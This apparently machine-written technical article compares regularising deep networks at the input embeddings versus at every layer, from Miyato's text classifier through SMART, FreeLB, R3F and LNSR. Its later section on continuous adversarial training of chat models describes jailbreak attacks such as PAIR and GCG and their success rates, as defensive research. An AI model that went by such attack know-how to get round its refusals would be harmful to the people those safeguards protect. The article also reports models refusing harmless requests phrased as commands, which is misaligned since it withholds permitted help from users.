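# Regularising a deep network at its input embeddings or at every layer: which makes it robust

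## What it means to regularise a network at its input or at every layer

A deep neural network is a chain of simple functions, its layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable weights, usually bends the result with a fixed nonlinear function, and passes a new list on. In symbols, a network with L layers is

$$f(x) = f_L(f_{L-1}(\cdots f_1(x)\cdots)),$$

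and any vector that one layer passes to the next inside the chain is a hidden representation. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers on a set of examples.

A network can do well on its training examples and still be fragile, so that a change to the input too small for a person to notice flips its answer. Regularisation is anything added to training that keeps a network from fitting those examples in an overcomplicated way. One family of regularisers makes the network smoother, so that nearby inputs give nearby outputs. Researchers disagree about whether to apply these regularisers at the input or at every layer.

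For images, the meaning of "nearby" is clear, since a pixel can get slightly brighter and the result is still an image. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token is a tiny step away from "good". *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) therefore adapts image methods to text by perturbing the input embeddings. A text network first looks up each token in an embedding table, a matrix with one row of trainable numbers per token. That row is the input embedding, and because its entries are real numbers, an experimenter can shift it by any amount, though the shifted row usually doesn't correspond to any token.

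### Measuring smoothness

*A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) calls smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". Four quantities make it precise.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest K for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le K\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The function f(x) = 3x has constant 3: inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart.

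The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, the matrix's spectral norm is also the layer's Lipschitz constant.

The Jacobian is the matrix of all of a function's first derivatives at one point. For f(x₁, x₂) = (2x₁, x₁x₂) at the point (1, 3), its rows are (2, 0) and (3, 1), so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the two outputs by 0.02 and 0.03.

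The Hessian contains a function's second derivatives, so it measures curvature. For f(x) = x² it equals 2 everywhere. At x = 3, where the slope is 6, a step of 0.1 raises the output by 0.61, of which 0.60 comes from the slope and 0.01 from the curvature.

The Jacobian describes the function near one point, while the Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, so the spectral norm of the Jacobian at any point never exceeds the Lipschitz constant. Jukić and Šnajder, in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*, use this link to build a computable penalty. They penalise the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and is never smaller than the spectral norm. In the example just given, the Frobenius norm is 3.74 and the spectral norm is 3.70.

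*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Layers with constants 2 and 3, for example, make a network with a constant of 6 or less. Common nonlinear functions add little stretch. The rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1, and Luo and colleagues find that the S-shaped sigmoid has constant 1/4, where earlier literature had put it at 1. Most of the stretching therefore happens in the weight matrices. Much of the later argument depends on the product being only an upper bound.

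### Random noise and worst-case perturbations

How fragile a network looks depends heavily on how the perturbation is chosen. Random noise has a direction drawn by chance, while a worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation has the direction that does the most harm for its size. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the length of the shortest change that flips a classifier's label with the distance needed to flip it in a random direction. If the input has d numbers and the boundary between labels is nearly flat, the random distance is longer by a factor of about √d. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 numbers, that factor is about 55, so a classifier can withstand a lot of random noise even when a much smaller worst-case change would flip its label. An attacker who can search only a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions needs a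 change about 10 times larger than the worst-case one.

Adversarial training aims straight at the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part searches an allowed set S for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss L on an example x with label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss on these perturbed examples. For images, S usually limits how much any single pixel may change.

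Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from a random point inside the allowed set and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It moves every coordinate a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, pulls the result back into the allowed set if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

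$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Π stands for the pulling back. In the image experiments, a pixel could change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and training used seven steps of 2 levels each.

### Accuracy, noise resilience and robust accuracy

Papers in this area tend to use "robust" for three things. Ordinary test accuracy is the share of new, unaltered examples that a network labels correctly. Noise resilience is how well that accuracy holds up under random corruption. Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the network labels correctly under every perturbation in a stated set. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition for its public leaderboard of defended image classifiers.

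Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy because computing it exactly is intractable. Researchers instead attack the network and measure how often it still classifies correctly. The result is only an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on more examples. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against twenty. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

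Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images, though by less than it once did. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, the leaderboard's battery of four attacks, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. Anyone reading that a regulariser "improves performance" therefore needs to know whether clean accuracy or accuracy under attack rose.

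Language research mostly reports ordinary accuracy. The usual benchmark has been GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), nine English tasks that test, for instance, whether a model can judge a sentence's grammar or sentiment, or whether one sentence follows from another. It is old, and models have little room left to improve on it. By May 2019 the best model already scored 83.9, against 87.1 for non-expert people (Nangia and Bowman, *Human vs. Muppet*, 2019).

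Jiang, He and colleagues (2019) use the word "robust" in the title of *SMART* to describe their fine-tuning (further training of a ready-made model on a particular task), but their main results are GLUE scores. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, add noise during training, but they report the average score on four GLUE tasks and how much it varies across 25 random restarts. Jukić and Šnajder, more carefully, run separate tests for accuracy on clean text, on text with noise added to the embeddings, and on text in which a placeholder replaces up to a fifth of the tokens, though none of these tests is an attack. Miyato and colleagues said that their method was only a regulariser and not a defence, because a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

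### Where the perturbation enters, where the change is measured, which weights are limited

"Regularising the input" has a similar ambiguity, because a method involves three separate decisions and the phrase could describe any of them. Hua and colleagues' penalty makes two of the three visible:

$$\sum_{r=b}^{L} \lambda^{b,r}\,\big\|f^{b,r}(x^b+\varepsilon) - f^{b,r}(x^b)\big\|^2.$$

Noise ε is added at the input of layer b, the perturbation site. The sum compares the noisy and clean versions at the output of layer b and of every later layer r, the penalty sites, with each comparison weighted by λ. If b is the first layer and only the last term of the sum is kept, the method perturbs the input and penalises only the output. SMART has the same form, but it searches for the worst perturbation, whereas Hua and colleagues draw one at random.

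Methods also differ in what they compare the perturbed output with. Adversarial training measures the loss against the correct label, while SMART compares the perturbed output with the network's output on the unperturbed input, which needs no label.

A penalty on derivatives fits the same scheme. Hua and colleagues show that for small noise of standard deviation σ, the expected squared change is σ² times the squared size of the Jacobian, plus a curvature term from the Hessian. For f(x) = 3x and σ = 0.1, this is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, since a linear function has no curvature. Penalising the Jacobian with respect to a layer's input is therefore close to penalising the response to very small noise added to that input.

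The third decision concerns the weights. Some methods cap the spectral norm of each weight matrix, without adding a perturbation or measuring a change. Rosca and colleagues contrast these caps, which apply to each layer and all possible inputs, with penalties on the gradient from input to output, which act mainly around the training data and limit how much the whole network stretches its input without setting a limit for each layer.

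A two-layer network with one weight per layer shows how these decisions differ. The first layer computes h = ax and the second computes y = bh, with no nonlinear function. The network computes y = 2x both when a = 4 and b = ½ and when a = ½ and b = 4. The table lists the sum of squared changes that each kind of method would penalise for a perturbation of 0.1.

| Method | Perturbation enters at | Change measured at | Weights limited | Penalty, a = 4, b = ½ | Penalty, a = ½, b = 4 |
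|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to output | x | y | none | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Input to every layer | x | h and y | none | 0.20 | 0.0425 |
| Hidden layer to output | h | y | none | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Cap on each layer | nowhere | nowhere | a and b, at most 1 | a breaks the cap | b breaks the cap |

The methods in the top two rows perturb the network at the same place and differ only in where they measure the change. The input-to-output and hidden-layer methods both measure the change at y and differ only in where they perturb the network. The input-to-output penalty depends only on the product ab, so it is the same for both settings of the weights. The every-layer penalty is far lower when the first layer shrinks its input, and the hidden-layer penalty is far lower when the second layer does. The cap is the most restrictive of the four methods, because the network cannot compute y = 2x when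 both weights are at most 1.

An input-side method also trains the layers after the first. The input-to-output penalty is (0.1ab)², so lowering it pushes both a and b towards zero. In a deep network, a penalty at the output likewise sends gradients back through every layer to the embedding table.

### The embedding table and the response to changed embeddings

"Regularising the input embeddings" can also mean acting on the embedding table as a set of parameters, for example by penalising the size of its entries or pulling the rows of related words together. Such a penalty depends only on the values in the table, not on what later layers do with them. Penalising the response instead means shifting an embedding and measuring the effect on later layers.

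Wu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Shared Embeddings*, describe their method as regularising the embedding layer, but it falls somewhere between regularising the input and regularising every layer. During training, it occasionally swaps one row of the embedding table for another, typically with a probability of about 1%. The later layers also train on the swapped embeddings, so they learn to cope with altered inputs, but no term in the loss compares the altered output with the clean one.

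The two kinds of regularisation also interact, as Miyato and colleagues noticed. Suppose the perturbation has a fixed size. If training multiplies every embedding by 10 and divides the next layer's weights by 10, the clean outputs don't change, but the response to the perturbation falls to a tenth and a squared penalty on it falls to a hundredth. The network is no smoother in any useful sense. Miyato and colleagues prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance, so their method constrains the embedding table to keep the penalty on the response meaningful.

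Jiang and colleagues perturb the input embeddings and penalise the resulting change in the output, which they argue controls the complexity of the whole model. Hua and colleagues, and later Jukić and Šnajder, argue that the intermediate layers need to be smoothed directly. A separate line of work constrains each layer's weights.

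## The case for regularising at the input embeddings

Researchers who regularise at the input argue that an attacker, or a user who types carelessly, can change only the text that goes into a language model. Neither can directly change the vector that the seventh layer passes to the eighth, so any disturbance there began at the input. On this view, if the output holds steady for every nearby input, the layers in between need no protection of their own. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, add that an adversary working on embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one working on text, since it can make changes that no edit of the words could produce.

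In the two-layer example, lowering the input-to-output penalty shrank both weights, although only x moved. The same holds in a deep network, because backpropagation, the procedure that works out how the loss depends on each weight, runs through the whole chain. Write h̃₀ = x + δ for the perturbed embedding and h̃ₖ = fₖ(h̃ₖ₋₁) for what each layer then passes on. The gradient for the weights Wₖ of layer k is

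$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde h_k}\,\frac{\partial \tilde h_k}{\partial W_k},$$

and both factors depend on the perturbed hidden representations, so layer k trains on whatever disturbance reaches it. A gradient in every layer doesn't prove that every layer ends up smooth, but it does mean that no layer escapes the training.

The last argument is that regularising at the input embeddings can require fewer settings. Miyato and colleagues' method adds one, the size ε of the perturbation. Hua and colleagues' layer-wise penalty needs a starting layer and a weight for each later layer, which can mean a dozen settings for a twelve-layer model.

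### Miyato's text classifier

The method of Miyato and colleagues needs a single gradient. They compute g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to all the embeddings in a text, and step against it:

$$r = -\varepsilon\, g/\|g\|_2.$$

The classifier then trains on the shifted embeddings as well as the clean ones. A second version, virtual adversarial training, looks for the shift that most changes the model's output. This requires no labels, so the model can also train on unlabelled text.

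They tested both on an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 7.39% without either method, 6.21% with the first and 5.91% with the second. Replacing the worst-case shift with random noise lowered the error rate to 6.78% at best, about 40% of the largest reduction. Adversarial training also rearranged the embedding table, moving "bad" from the third-nearest word to "good" to the nineteenth. The two were presumably close in the ordinary model because they occur in the same places in sentences.

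The method could also make results worse. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets, virtual adversarial training alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. The paper suggests that the penalty, computed on millions of unlabelled reviews, outweighed the loss on fewer than 10,000 labelled ones.

### SMART, step by step

By 2019 most language researchers were fine-tuning large ready-made models such as BERT and RoBERTa, often on only a few thousand examples. Jiang and colleagues worried that such large models would overfit so little data, and designed SMART to hold them back. Its objective adds a smoothness term to the ordinary task loss:

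$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\tilde x_i - x_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i;\theta),\, f(x_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here xᵢ is the embedded text, x̃ᵢ a perturbed copy, and ℓₛ a measure of how far apart the two outputs are.

Each training step begins with a search for a perturbation of the embeddings that increases the divergence. SMART first adds small random noise to the embeddings, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean embeddings and the gradient there gives no direction. It then computes the gradient of the divergence with respect to every coordinate, rescales it so that the largest entry is 1, and takes a step of 0.001 in that direction. It clips the result so that no coordinate lies more than ε = 0.00001 from its clean value. Because the step is a hundred times this limit, any coordinate with more than a few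 per cent of the largest gradient ends up at the edge of the allowed range. The experiments used one such step.

Next comes the comparison. For classification, ℓₛ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two lists of probabilities P and Q is

$$\ell_s(P,Q) = \sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k} + \sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

Suppose the clean output gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the perturbation moves them to 0.6 and 0.4. The first sum is 0.23 and the second 0.31, so the divergence is 0.54. It would be zero if the perturbation left the output unchanged.

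The last step adds the task loss to λ times the smoothness term. If the first class is correct, the task loss on the clean text is −log 0.9, or 0.11. Jiang and colleagues tried λ = 1, 3 and 5. With λ = 1 the total is 0.64, and with λ = 5 it is 2.79, nearly all of it from the smoothness term. The gradient of this total is then used to update the weights.

SMART also penalises the model for moving its outputs far from those of a running average of its earlier versions, which makes it harder to credit its gains to the smoothness term. On RTE, a GLUE task with about 2,500 training examples in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised BERT-base from 63.5% to 71.2%. The smoothness term alone also reached 71.2%, and the second penalty alone reached 70.8%, so either one gives all or nearly all of the gain. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, the smoothness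 term helped more: the full method scored 85.6%, smoothness alone 85.4%, the second penalty alone 84.8% and ordinary fine-tuning 84.5%.

### FreeLB, ALUM and R3F

FreeLB keeps the label in the loss, as Mądry and colleagues did for images, but trains the model on every perturbation along the search path. Training with projected gradient descent uses only the last perturbation, although each pass along the way also yields the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Zhu and colleagues average these gradients and update the weights once.

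FreeLB raised the overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. To check whether the model had also become smoother, Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 gradient steps to search around each correctly classified example for the embedding change that raised the loss most. On CoLA, the GLUE task about grammar, the median rise was 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning. So FreeLB flattens the loss around the inputs, at least as measured in embedding space.

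Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, moved SMART's smoothness term into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to fill in missing words in raw text. Their method, ALUM, drops SMART's second ingredient. Comparing the model's output with its clean output, rather than with the label, suits this stage because several words may fit a gap equally well and the label is often only one of them.

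ALUM trained BERT-base for a million steps, adding the smoothness term in the second half. Because the term makes training slower, Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT for 1.6 million steps, which takes about the same computing time. On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, the standard model scored 88.5, the longer-trained one 89.6 and ALUM 90.8. On ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool earlier models, their accuracies were 47.4%, 47.8% and 50.1%, respectively. ANLI's examples are fixed, though, and nobody searched for inputs that would fool ALUM in particular.

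*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduces R3F, which adds random noise to the embeddings instead of searching for an adversarial perturbation. Like SMART, it penalises the symmetrised divergence between the model's predictions with and without the perturbation. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, ordinary training takes 3 units per step, R3F takes 4, and SMART or FreeLB takes at least 6. A variant, R4F, also caps the spectral norms of the weight matrices in the final classifier.

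To test the network's internal representations, Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. R3F or R4F came first on all six, ahead of SMART and ordinary fine-tuning. Regularising at the input had apparently made the internal representations more useful, which gives some support to the claim that its effects reach past the first layer, though the experiment did not measure whether those representations were smoother.

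All four methods have results for RoBERTa-large on MNLI and CoLA. MNLI scores are accuracies, and CoLA scores are correlations with human judgement, multiplied by 100.

| Method | How it picks the perturbation | What it compares the perturbed output with | MNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | nothing | 90.2 | 68.0 |
| FreeLB | several gradient steps | correct label | 90.6 | 71.1 |
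| SMART | one gradient step | clean output | 91.1 | 70.6 |
| ALUM (in pre-training) | one gradient step | clean output | 90.9 | 68.2 |
| R3F | random draw | clean output | 91.1 | 71.2 |

The gains are real but small, and slight differences between R3F and FreeLB shouldn't decide which is better, because R3F reports the best of ten runs and FreeLB the median of five. R3F's result is also hard to reconcile with Miyato's, since random noise was clearly worse than a worst-case shift for the LSTM but no worse for RoBERTa. I think much of the benefit in fine-tuning comes from keeping a good pre-trained model from drifting, which would also explain why SMART's second ingredient did so well alone on RTE.

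### Continuous adversarial training of large language models

Attacks became a concern again with chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its makers trained it to refuse, and the obvious defence is to train on jailbreaks. Finding one in real text is slow because tokens are discrete, so the search can't follow a gradient directly. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on jailbreaks, needs 2,565 forward passes to build one training example.

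Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether training against shifted embeddings would protect a model from attacks made of real text. For a harmful request, their method CAT uses ten forward and ten backward passes to search for a shift δ in the embeddings that makes a particular harmful answer as likely as possible, with each token's shift no longer than ε. It then trains the model, with that shift applied, to make a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. It also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The radius ε was 5% to 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Although the shift was applied at the input, training updated small add-on matrices in all the linear layers.

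The training took at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. The researchers tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 40% of the time against the Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against the one trained with CAT. No attack in the main comparison succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, a variant that measures answers against the original model's probabilities and needs no ordinary conversations for training. But PAIR often succeeded against the CAT versions of Phi-3-mini and Mistral.

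When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on Gemma without the embedding attack, robustness didn't improve, so the earlier gains came from the perturbation. Across versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks also correlated at 0.99 with the loss under GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only about four versions.

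Some of the models' safety is also crude. The researchers noticed that their models, as well as R2D2, tended to refuse requests phrased as commands and accept the same requests phrased politely, whether or not the content was harmful.

### A proof that a larger radius helps

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical account of why shifting embeddings should protect against changes to the text. It analyses a model simple enough to solve.

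The model learns in context, meaning it works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains N examples, pairs of a vector xᵢ and a number yᵢ = w·xᵢ, where w is a hidden vector that differs from prompt to prompt. The prompt ends with a new vector, and the model must predict its number. The model is a linear transformer with a single attention layer, which omits the usual nonlinear function. An embedding matrix W first maps every xᵢ to Wxᵢ.

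During training, an adversary shifts each embedded example by up to ε. At test time the adversary works on the raw input instead, and shifts the last M examples by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak might add a string to the end of a request. Fu and Wang can't solve the training problem exactly, so they replace its loss with a larger one that has a closed form, solve that, and bound the error R of the resulting model under the test-time attack:

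$$R \le O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. With singular values of 2 and 1, and leaving out the attack's factor, the fraction is 17 when ε = 0, 8.5 when ε = 1, and 1 when ε = 2. A larger radius in embedding space therefore gives a better guarantee against changes to the raw input.

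The bound is sure to fall as ε grows only if the singular values of the trained matrix stay fixed, but that matrix itself depends on ε. If training made the embeddings ten times larger, the fraction at ε = 2 would be back at 17.0. Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings to prevent this. A large ε can also make the model less useful, which the bound doesn't measure. In the formula for the trained model's prediction, ε² appears inside a matrix inverse, so with W fixed a very large ε pushes every prediction towards zero. A model that always predicts zero can't be attacked, but it is useless. Xhonneux and colleagues saw the same trade-off in Gemma, where larger radii made the model more robust but less useful.

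The bound also suggests a regulariser. Large singular values raise the numerator and a small σ_min lowers the denominator, so Fu and Wang add to CAT a penalty on their spread:

$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2.$$

If both singular values in the example were 1.5, the fraction at ε = 1 would be 1.7 instead of 8.5. The resulting method, ER-CAT, penalises both the embedding table and the response to shifted embeddings.

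They tested it on six models with ε fixed at 5%, using 100 harmful requests and six attacks. Four attacks add optimised token strings to a request, and the other two, including PAIR, rewrite it. The table gives the average success rate over all six attacks. Usefulness is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to a reference model's.

| Model | Attack success (%): original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness (%): original | CAT | ER-CAT |
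|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2 | 12.4 | 5.7 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 12.5 | 9.0 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT cut attack success on every model, but it also made every model less useful, especially Mistral, which became drastically less useful. The case for the added regulariser is weaker. Compared with CAT, ER-CAT left Vicuna and Mistral much more useful but slightly less robust, and Llama-2 and Qwen more robust but slightly less useful. On Llama-3.1 it was worse on both counts. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.1, where CAT gave it 0.5, and this difference could by itself make a model more useful. When Fu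 and Wang varied β from 0.2 to 1, neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend. They suspect that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients masks the effect of β.

### Distances between embeddings and changes of words

Miyato and colleagues themselves raised the oldest objection to this approach, that a shifted embedding matches no word. A ball around an embedding contains many points that no text can produce, and it may contain none of the changes an attacker could make. Suppose two tokens have embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions. They lie about 1.4 lengths apart, which is fourteen times the largest radius in CAT. Calling an adversary confined to the ball "strictly stronger" is then an overstatement, because swapping one word for another takes the input well outside the ball.

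Experiments have found a mismatch between perturbations of embeddings and changes to real words. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), researchers optimised embeddings that made a model misbehave, then tried to replace them with the nearest real tokens. The replacements were often so far away that the attack stopped working. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a comparison of defences against word substitution, FreeLB protected better without its limit on the perturbation's size and with more search steps, and accuracy on clean text also rose. These results fit the idea that the original radius was too small to matter for real words.

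According to the theory, the two distances don't have to match. In Fu and Wang's bound, the training radius ε and the attack radius ρ are separate quantities in separate spaces, and a larger ε helps whatever ρ is. They argue that the setting carries over to language models because these also embed linearly. Looking up a token is the same as multiplying the embedding matrix by a vector with a single 1 in that token's position.

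This answers only part of the objection, because the theory's attacker can still change an input vector by any small amount, while a real one has to replace one token with another, and the proof covers only one linear layer doing regression. Experiments provide a better answer, since models trained only on shifted embeddings resisted attacks made of real tokens. Even so, MixAT adds attacks on real tokens to the training, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its running time as comparable to CAT's. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) credits embedding attacks with considerable gains against real-token attacks, but argues for covering a wider range of prompts. Other researchers kept the continuous search but applied the perturbation at the hidden layers instead of the embeddings, a line of work traced in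 *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

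## The case for penalising or perturbing every layer

Regularising at the input does not determine what happens to a disturbance on its way to the output. Hua and colleagues measured this in BERT-large, a 24-layer model, after fine-tuning it on MRPC, a GLUE task in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. They added random noise to one layer's output, scaled to 5% of that output's length, and recorded how far each later layer's output moved from its clean value. They repeated this with the noise starting at different layers. The noise died down quickly in the lower layers but became erratic in the higher ones, some of which amplified it.

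Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Pre-trained Language Model Fine-tuning with Noise Stability Regularization*, found the same pattern in RoBERTa-large, where the problem occurred roughly between layers 14 and 20. By contrast, in VGG-19, a convolutional image network trained on CIFAR-10, noise at 10% of a layer's length fades rapidly from layer to layer. The transformer's more complex attention layers may explain the difference, but the two networks also differ in their data and training.

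Hua and colleagues also tested whether damping noise is related to accuracy. They fine-tuned several models on MRPC, put noise into the first layer of each, and found that the models that damped it better tended to be more accurate, with the clearest differences in the higher layers. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because it comes from one task with 408 validation examples, and less overfitting could make a model both steadier and more accurate. Testing whether steadier layers cause better accuracy requires making the layers steadier and measuring the effect.

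It is hard to calculate from theory how noise will travel through a network. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) derives how closely a rectifier's clean and noisy outputs agree, assuming that every input is normally distributed and that the noise either rescales it or replaces it with a fresh draw. The paper concedes that such assumptions can be "quite detrimental" to the analysis. Measuring the change at each layer during training avoids the need for them.

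### Layer-wise Noise Stability Regularization

Hua and colleagues turned the measurement into a training method, Layer-wise Noise Stability Regularization (LNSR), which adds the penalty from the first section to the task loss. The method adds noise at layer b and penalises the squared change, weighted by λ, at that layer and every later one. Each text therefore goes through the network twice, once without noise and once with it. The 2021 version gave every layer a weight λ of 1, and the 2022 version chose weights between 0.2 and 1 for each task.

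In the main experiments b is the first layer, so the noise is added to the word embeddings, as in SMART. Hua and colleagues support measuring the change at every layer, not only at the output, by citing work on distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. Imitating the larger network's middle layers as well as its final outputs has worked better than imitating the outputs alone.

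Generating the noise takes little computation. For a text of M tokens with d numbers each, it takes about Md operations, while an adversarial search with T steps through L layers takes about TLM²d. For ten tokens, ten layers and one search step, the search takes a hundred times as many operations. LNSR still needs a second run through the network, as R3F does.

Anyone reimplementing the method should check the noise scale. Hua and colleagues describe the noise as a fixed 5% of the embedding's length, but their scaling factor, 0.05‖x‖²/‖ε‖², squares both lengths. This gives 5% only if the embedding and the unscaled noise are equally long, so the squares are probably a mistake.

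LNSR still beat ordinary fine-tuning when the noise entered at higher layers, though usually by less. The LNSR paper concludes that noise at a low layer works better because it affects more of the network. But raising b, the layer where the noise enters, also removes every penalty below b, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the noise's position from the effect of the number of layers penalised.

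The 2022 paper adds a second way to draw the noise, which partly answers the objection that a shifted embedding matches no word. For each token, "in-manifold" LNSR finds the ten nearest rows of the embedding table and subtracts the token's own row from each. It makes these ten directions perpendicular to one another, multiplies each by a random number, and adds them up. The noise moves the embedding of "good" only along directions defined by its neighbours, instead of along all 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large's embeddings. Hua and colleagues cite evidence that BERT's embeddings locally vary in fewer than ten dimensions, which would make most ordinary noise irrelevant to real text. The shifted embedding still doesn't match any word, and it can end up beyond the region the neighbours span.

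### How a penalty on noise becomes a penalty on derivatives

To see what LNSR does to the network, take a single output number f and write J for its Jacobian, here just a row of slopes, and H for its Hessian. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slope and curvature at a point, gives

$$f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x)\approx J\varepsilon+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon.$$

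LNSR penalises the square of this. Averaged over the noise, the square has three parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(J\varepsilon)^2\big]+\mathbb E\big[J\varepsilon\cdot\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon\big]+\tfrac14\,\mathbb E\big[(\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon)^2\big].$$

In the slope part, the products of two different noise values average to zero, since the values are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Only the squares remain, and they add up to σ²‖J‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The mixed part contains products of three noise values and averages to zero as well. The curvature part contains products of four, and for normally distributed noise these leave

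$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x))^2\big]\approx\sigma^2\|J\|^2+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}\Big[(\mathrm{Tr}\,H)^2+2\|H\|_F^2\Big].$$

Tr H is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries. For a layer with many outputs, the penalty sums this expression over all outputs. Reducing the penalty reduces both the slopes and the curvature. Such a penalty on derivatives is a Tikhonov regulariser.

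Hua and colleagues' printed formula has the same components but misstates the curvature term, because it omits some of the Hessian's entries and multiplies the rest by σ² instead of σ⁴. For f(x) = x² at x = 3 with σ = 0.1, the correct total is 0.3603, of which curvature contributes 0.0003, whereas the printed formula gives 0.01 for curvature. With small noise and one input, LNSR is almost purely a penalty on slopes. Curvature can matter more with many inputs, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to the gradient, while the average curvature over all directions still contributes in full.

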